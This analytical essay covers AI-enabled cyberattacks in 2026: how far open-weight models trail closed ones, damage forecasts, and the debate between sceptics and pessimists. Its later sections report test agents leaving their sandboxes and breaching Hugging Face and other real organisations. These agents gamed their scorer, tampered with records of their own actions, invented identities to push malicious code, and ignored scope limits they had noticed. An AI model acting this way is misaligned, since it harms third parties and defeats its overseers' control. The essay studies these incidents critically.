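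But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and nobody was responding to alarms. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it didn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

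### Losses, and AI's share of them

Hacking was already causing billions of dollars in losses before AI could do much of it. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide, according to attacksurfaceai's *Cyber Superstorms*. It exploited the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, a ransomware worm that had locked more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries within days. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to CSIS's *Who Pays?* The theft came months before the first publicly reported intrusions run largely by AI.

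CSIS, a Washington think tank, says that a single attack can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, and that attacks which disrupt many firms can cost economies billions. It thinks AI could multiply these losses. A rise in losses wouldn't be enough to confirm that forecast, because victims usually can't see what tools the intruder used. If ransomware losses doubled next year, the cause might be AI, but it might also be more gangs, larger ransom demands or more complete reporting by victims.

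Counts of exploited flaws are also a poor measure of how often attackers use AI. VulnCheck saw attackers use hardly any of the catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, but an attacker can have a model write an exploit for a flaw that a person discovered.

The time from disclosure to attack is probably the most useful figure to watch, because a model that reads patches and writes exploits, as Google's exploit_agent was built to do, should shorten it. But attackers were already moving quickly before such systems existed. When a flaw in Windows' DNS server became public in 2020, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave organisations only 24 hours to install the patch. So a shorter interval in 2026 would be evidence of AI's influence only if investigators could also show that AI wrote the exploits.

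Public figures so far are enough to rule out a very large and visible wave of damage, but not to establish what share of the world's hacking losses AI caused, or whether it caused almost none of them.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimate is based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

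AISI has fewer networks than short tasks, so it trusts the second comparison less. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

Other researchers get similar numbers. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put the lag at 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that since 2024 the length of hacking task a model can complete had doubled every 5.7 months. On those figures, open models can do tasks about half as long as closed models can. A lag of 4 months would mean closed models handle tasks about 1.6 times as long, and a lag of 7 months about 2.3 times as long:

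2^(4/5.7) ≈ 1.6 and 2^(7/5.7) ≈ 2.3

The calculation assumes steady progress, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made a jump in April. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

Open models also cost less to run. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

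#### Whether one has matched Mythos Preview

The first claims that the capability had spread were premature. SecureWorld's *Alert* announced in its headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but AISI's tests put the model well below Mythos overall. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did too. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which could rarely turn a flaw into a working exploit.

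Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better but was still well behind the leading models. AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far a model gets towards a finished exploit. CAISI gave it 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, according to a social media post in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

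The strongest candidate is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise, and it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored lower. Z.ai held back the model's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, then let anyone download them.

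Anthropic had given its partners a head start of almost five months over the release of GLM-5.3, while Z.ai gave its own partners two weeks. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai justified this by saying advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to customers of a few companies. Buterin and Fort argue for broad access on similar grounds.

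In September Anthropic concluded that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. The same tricks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits from this comparison, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

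Later tests showed weaker results. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, had never seen an open model do better, but leading closed models did. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so the comparison is with closed models from January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

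| Open-weight model | Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Level with Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI | ExploitBench | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Axios | CyberGym | 84.5%, ahead of Fable 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | AsiaOne | 13 multi-stage attacks | 3 completed at least once |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Index of cyber tests | 6–7 months behind closed models |

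Two tests in November suggested an even smaller gap, but neither included Mythos Preview. Mediafax, citing WIRED, says a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives on two simulated company networks, against about 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. The gap was wider on the harder network, where the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model achieved 27. In the other test, a DeepSeek model found 93% of the flaws planted in a set of web applications and beat every closed model tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* notes that the models were given leads to follow, so the test didn't measure how well they could search unaided.

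By December, an open-weight model could turn flaws into complete exploits unaided, the ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. The open-weight model was probably less reliable than Mythos Preview, but that difference matters less to an attacker who can pay for many attempts than to someone comparing benchmark scores.

#### Who predicted the speed

In April Dean Ball thought Mythos-level hacking was probably one to two years from being generally available. Mowshowitz agreed, and guessed developers other than the leading American companies would take closer to two years, because they would have trouble copying such a large model. Ethan Mollick, another commentator Mowshowitz quotes, said security chiefs had six to nine months at most. Kapoor and Narayanan said publicly available models were at most a few months behind.

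If GLM-5.3 counts as Mythos-level, it arrived in under five months, and Mowshowitz's guess was more than a year too slow. On Barry's stricter measure, nobody outside the leading companies had caught up by August, but the guess would probably still be too slow by about that much unless open models then stalled. The normal-technology advocates did better on this question than the pessimist did, but the faster spread doesn't make the world safer, because it gives attackers strong tools sooner.

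### Greenblatt's estimate and what became of it

Few pessimists have estimated the damage in dollars. Greenblatt did in April, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. He expected hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of about $1 trillion, if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in February or if it did so the day after his comment. He expected tens of billions if Anthropic had instead kept control of the model and sold access in early March, with safeguards put together in a few weeks. He didn't think this would have caused much chaos in the life of a typical American.

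Greenblatt offered these figures to correct his earlier comments on the risk from Mythos, which he called "wrong, or at least poor communication". He described his new views as those of a non-expert with low confidence. He also rejected a claim by another user, Tenobrus, that there would be huge economic and social damage within days. Greenblatt didn't expect that even from an open release.

He corrected himself towards less alarm in the week when his side of the argument seemed to be winning, which is unusual for a writer. He also replaced a loose claim with amounts and conditions that readers can compare with what happens. But his wording doesn't make clear whether he had changed his mind or only expressed the same view better. No new event prompted the correction, so readers can't tell from it what evidence would change his mind.

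Greenblatt's upper figures are very large by historical standards. Damage of $200 billion would equal 20 NotPetya attacks, or more than 130 thefts the size of Bybit's. A 2025 GovAI survey of security experts and forecasters, conducted before Mythos Preview existed, and GovAI's risk model suggest that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build elite exploits, data-destroying worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year. Greenblatt's estimate is roughly a hundred times higher, but it covers every kind of attack, not just worms.

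The release of GLM-5.3 comes closest to a test. If an open model caused $200 billion of damage spread evenly over a year, about $50 billion would occur in the first three months. That is five times the damage from NotPetya and would be hard to miss. No damage on that scale was known by early December.

The test is weaker than it looks for three reasons. Greenblatt was writing about a release before any repairs, whereas GLM-5.3 came out after Project Glasswing's partners had worked on their software for months. GLM-5.3 may also be weaker than the model he was writing about. Finally, he didn't say how long the damage would take, only that it wouldn't all come within days. A criminal who downloads a model in September may need until the next year to build a business around it.

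The evidence therefore supports a lower estimate of the damage a Mythos-like open model does when it arrives after several months of patching. The figure for a February release can't be tested, because nobody released such a model then. It would still help if Greenblatt said what he would have expected from GLM-5.3.

### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay in May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement. Having granted that attackers needn't wait for slow adoption, they argue that governments should not respond with what they call extraordinary intervention.

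They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They don't rule such measures out, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case they require for it. Their objections don't cover Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, which was the company's own choice. They also think that testing models before release could help defenders by giving them time to prepare.

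They object to relying on restriction for longer than that. The nuclear non-proliferation system could control enriched uranium because it is hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, they argue, so governments trying to keep dangerous models from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to company-hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They cite the American government's attempts to control encryption software. Courts and officials later rolled back those controls, and encryption then became the basis of online banking.

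The release of GLM-5.3 supports the practical part of this argument. A Chinese company made the model, so an American licensing law would not have stopped its release. A pessimist can reply that this is a reason for an international agreement, and that a few months are valuable if defenders use them. AISI also treats the gap as time to prepare.

#### A narrower view or the same one

Kapoor and Narayanan say they aren't changing their position and that their 2025 essay already separated its argument about misuse from its argument about slow adoption. The essay's use of the fuzzer precedent supports this, so their reply mainly restates their earlier view on hacking.

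It does limit the reassurance a reader can take from the phrase "normal technology". Someone who found the view comforting because change would take decades can no longer rely on that for hacking. The claim that defenders with the same tools will keep up with attackers remains, as does the advice to invest in resilience. The new essay's warning about poorly defended organisations is also more pessimistic than the fuzzer comparison suggested.

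The weakest part of the position is its timing. Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments' record on resilience has been "underwhelming" and that America's federal government is bad at the slow, cooperative work resilience requires. Yet they expect dangerous capabilities to spread within months. If hospitals need years to become resilient and attackers need months to get the tools, neither restriction nor resilience will protect the hospitals in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan don't say how to get through that period if governments keep doing as little as they have.

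They argue against responding with more restrictions, because a country that relies on keeping models away from attackers is in greater danger if one technical advance makes such models cheap to train. This is a good argument for starting on resilience at once, but it doesn't show that resilience will be ready in time.

### No catastrophe yet

Mowshowitz warned in advance against treating the internet's survival as a victory for the sceptics. That warning makes sense if Project Glasswing works, because the project could have prevented damage that would otherwise have happened as forecast.

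Someone still has to show that restricting access to Mythos Preview prevented some damage, but there is some evidence that Glasswing's partners used their head start. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper that compares 13 American companies given the model with 267 Chinese technology firms that couldn't get it. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. The increase is only about 40% when they are compared with 26 large companies from outside China.

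Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily prevent attacks, and Anthropic had picked the companies itself. A better test would look at unrepaired software, where attackers should succeed if repairs are what has limited the damage. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* predicts that automated attacks will be opportunistic and exploit years of poor security and unfinished repairs. A source quoted by SecureWorld points to networked cameras, door controls and heating systems, which their owners rarely patch.

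Much software remained unrepaired in 2026. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still open in early November, and millions of machines run old versions of other software. As far as anyone knows, attackers had not done catastrophic damage by exploiting unrepaired software either, so repairs alone can't explain the absence of such damage. Until late August, Mowshowitz could also cite restricted access, since attackers outside a few companies probably had nothing as good as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 weakened that explanation, which becomes less convincing with each month that model is available.

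His third explanation is that people mostly don't do terrible things even when they can. He gave it in April, so it isn't an after-the-fact excuse. But it fits a quiet year, a quiet decade and a disaster next week equally well. If he uses whichever explanation is available at the time, the warning makes his forecast untestable. The warning would be fair if he said how long the quiet could last after open models became strong before he would consider the danger smaller.

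#### How much a quiet autumn proves

Sceptics can also claim too much. Suppose catastrophic attacks happen at random, on average *r* times a year. The chance of none in *t* years is then e^(−*rt*). The figures below give that chance for someone who expects one catastrophe a year and someone who expects one every ten years.

| Time since strong open-weight models became available | No catastrophe if the rate is one a year | No catastrophe if the rate is one in ten years |
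|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 98% |
| 1 year | 37% | 90% |
| 2 years | 14% | 82% |

By early December, only about three months had passed since the release of GLM-5.3. Even someone who expects a catastrophe every year would most likely have seen none in that time, so by the likelihood-ratio test, the absence of one is weak evidence against that expectation. Two years without a catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. A sceptic who starts counting in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, includes almost five extra months in which few attackers could have had such a model.

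The calculation leaves out criminals' learning time. If they need a year to build reliable tools around a model, the rate will be low at first and rise later, so a quiet early period is even weaker evidence of low risk. A pessimist who relies on this argument also has to accept that the second year should be worse than the first.

#### When every harm is transitional

Optimists can protect their forecasts in a similar way. Buterin, Carlini and colleagues, and Kapoor and Narayanan all expect a difficult period before defenders do well. Blank, in *Anthropic Mythos*, hopes that new defensive tools will "create a new equilibrium", qualified with "ultimately/hopefully". No attack will count against such a forecast if its supporters can describe each new one as part of the difficult period.

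They may be right that the danger from each flaw is temporary and still be wrong about the overall danger. Suppose a new model exposes a batch of flaws every six months, and a hospital takes nine months to install the repairs for each batch. Each batch is dangerous for only nine months, but the next one arrives before the hospital has finished repairing the last, so the hospital is always exposed to at least one.

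The transition ends only if new batches of bugs get smaller or hospitals patch faster. Both can be measured, so an optimist could name a year by which he expects one or the other. Buterin has not named one. GLM-5.3 comes close to meeting his condition that strong bug finders be openly available, so from September 2026 he can no longer put much of the blame for attackers' successes on restricted access.

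To check progress directly, Blank proposes that governments and security companies hold regular exercises in which one team attacks a network with AI and another defends it, and record the gap between them. AISI's tests on simulated networks measure only the attacking side, because nobody defends the networks. If defenders with up-to-date tools lost such exercises by as much in 2028 as in 2026, it would be hard to keep calling the attackers' advantage transitional.

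## AI agents that attacked outside systems without being told to

In several incidents in 2026, researchers gave AI agents a hacking exercise that was supposed to involve only test systems, and some of the agents attacked real organisations. Nobody had chosen these organisations as targets, whereas spies and criminals who use AI to break into organisations choose their victims or build a system to find them.

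These incidents are a separate kind of evidence because they show whether AI systems stay within their instructions. When a spy uses an AI agent to break into a chemical company, the agent is doing what the spy wants, so its success is evidence only about how well attackers do against defenders. If an agent breaks into a company nobody asked it to attack, its developer has also failed to control it.

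### How a test reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and were not supposed to be able to contact each other. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability.

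METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had turned an internal service for installing software into a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

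According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one worker to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

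Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent" on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. Three days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems. Its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials and, on 20 July, linked the activity to the intrusion.

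OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the software service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. About two days after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again.

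After the breach, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, stopped all use of the research model and cut its research systems' access to outside networks. It also extended automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing, and the monitoring can alert staff at any hour. In a later update, OpenAI said a significant number of workloads were still on hold until they met stricter security rules.

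### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents attacked because they were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions as the main motive for about 30. The two motives overlap, and METR's staff had no time to check the classifications carefully.

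The agents' earlier actions support METR's explanation. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked a company largely to find out how to fool that check. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

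An agent that steals answers cheats on one test, but one that learns to fool its examiner could also get around other kinds of oversight. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. Their written reasoning was almost always about deceiving the automated scorer, and very rarely about people.

Impossible tasks helped to cause this behaviour. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Compared with a task that some model had solved, an unsolved task was this many times as likely to come up:

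(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An impossible task explains why an agent would look for another way to pass, but not why it would treat an outside company as a permitted target. Many agents recognised that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face (HF). One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

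These records contradict Fortune (2026), which suggested in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His claim has more support, because at least one agent decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data. But 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them took part. None alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered it.

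METR's account also has limits. Two of its staff and Greenblatt, the researcher who had estimated the damage an open release of Mythos would do, spent six days at OpenAI. They had too much material to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They say it sometimes adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and they can't rule out that it lied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover both questions, which could take months.

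### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

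In each test, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that supplied it. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a real company's website had the same name. In four runs the model took credentials or other information from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

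Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

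The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams.

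### An agent that deceived people

On 4 August, five days after Anthropic published its findings, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. On 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped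 the runs within an hour.

Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. The tenth was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. But the Mythos 5 rate is not reliable, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them what they must not do there. It is now tightening its network controls, building monitoring that can block an action during a test, and adding checks that each task has a permitted solution.

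Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models. This is hard to believe of Hugging Face, which went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, or of AISI, which has no models to sell.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
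| Filters against dangerous hacking | Off | Off | Off |
| Problem with the task | No model had solved 22% of the tasks | Agents could not reach the intended target in two of the three incidents | In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, while reviewing old runs | AISI's security staff |
| Time from attack to halt | 9 days | About three months for the earliest | 3 days |
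| Known harm | Stolen credentials, private data and code | Stolen credentials, access to live data, malware on 15 systems | None |

### Whether better engineering would have been enough

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that ordinary security practice can control AI systems, and much of the evidence fits their view. Each of these tests had an obvious defect. Claude got into the three organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's agents used credentials left in a public dataset. They also worked through a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet, according to a Modal statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Willison files the episode under "accidental cyberattacks".

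OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company already knew what to look for when it made that estimate, so it may be too favourable. But staff had seen the problem in May and June, and stopping the tests then would have required no new technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor have more trouble explaining the two days after OpenAI rebuilt its software service. Engineers had closed the escape routes they knew about after learning that agents had taken over the service, but agents then got out through a previously unknown flaw. The case still doesn't refute the normal-technology view, because OpenAI put the same service back within the agents' reach without the monitoring and automatic shutdown that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

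They can therefore say that OpenAI didn't follow their advice. But OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI know as much about dangerous AI as anyone, and all three failed to contain their agents in a span of about four months. A hospital or a bank that runs capable agents is unlikely to do better without help.

The number of agents also makes containment harder. In Anthropic's review, 6 of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If OpenAI's agents strayed at that rate, independently of each other, the chance of at least one break-in among 20,000 agents would be

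1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^20,000 ≈ 57%

OpenAI says the instructions and tools in its products can make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems in this test. A rate 100 times lower would cut the chance of a compromise to just under 1% for each batch of 20,000 agents, but a company that ran hundreds of batches would still see one fairly often. The real agents were also not independent, because one that found a way out could tell the others.

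### Defences that work against any attacker

D/acc proponents want to harden every system, whether the attacker is a criminal, a spy or a stray test agent. Hugging Face had to repair the same flaws no matter who exploited them, and the open-source maintainer's refusal would have stopped a human attacker just as well. AISI also recommends ordinary precautions, though it warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

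Hugging Face's response supports Buterin's case for making defensive tools widely available. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with AI models hosted by other companies, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and hindered the work. OpenAI's agents had been running with the equivalent filters turned off. Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 events. Running it on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

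The example of OpenAI's own network fits Buterin's argument less well, because he relies on developers having strong bug finders. OpenAI had some of the strongest in the world, but nobody there had used one thoroughly on a service that its research systems depended on, so serious flaws in it remained unknown until OpenAI's agents found them. The company now uses its models to look for vulnerabilities in critical parts of its infrastructure.

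### How closely this resembles loss of control

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team is still unsure in January 2027 whether Agent-2 would hack into servers on its own. Real agents did so in July 2026 and tried to get past automated security checks, but their aim was to score well on a test. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own in any of the three incidents involving Claude, and says that Claude never tried to copy itself elsewhere.

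A pessimist can reply that an agent doesn't need strange goals to be dangerous. These agents had a trivial goal, and to pursue it they gathered credentials, recruited help and interfered with monitoring. An agent with a larger goal would have the same reasons to do so. The incidents support this argument, but they don't show how the agents would have behaved if the stakes had been higher or if people had tried to stop them.

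They also suggest that AI systems became able to seize some of their own servers sooner than one pessimist expected. Dean had put the chance that an AI could do this, if it tried, at only 1% even for December 2026. On 19 July 2026, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI began to remove them within a day, however, and Dean may have meant more lasting control, in which case the episode would not count against his forecast.

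The best evidence of misalignment, meaning that the models had learned to act against their developers' intentions, comes from before the July test. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", but more than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved by any model, so it was not unusual for an agent to be stuck on a task that seemed impossible. Impossible tasks also don't explain every case, because some of AISI's agents broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

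The filters were disabled, and both companies say their usual safeguards would have caught or blocked most of this behaviour. That is a reason not to expect the same from the products people buy. But a filter blocks a model's attempts without changing what it attempts. Developers turn filters off when they test their most capable models, so in those tests they depend on containment and on the model not attempting an attack.

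Anthropic changed its interpretation of its incidents, which was unwelcome for a company that sells the models. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had failed to warn it of "misalignment of this severity". It has since added tests to those checks, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.
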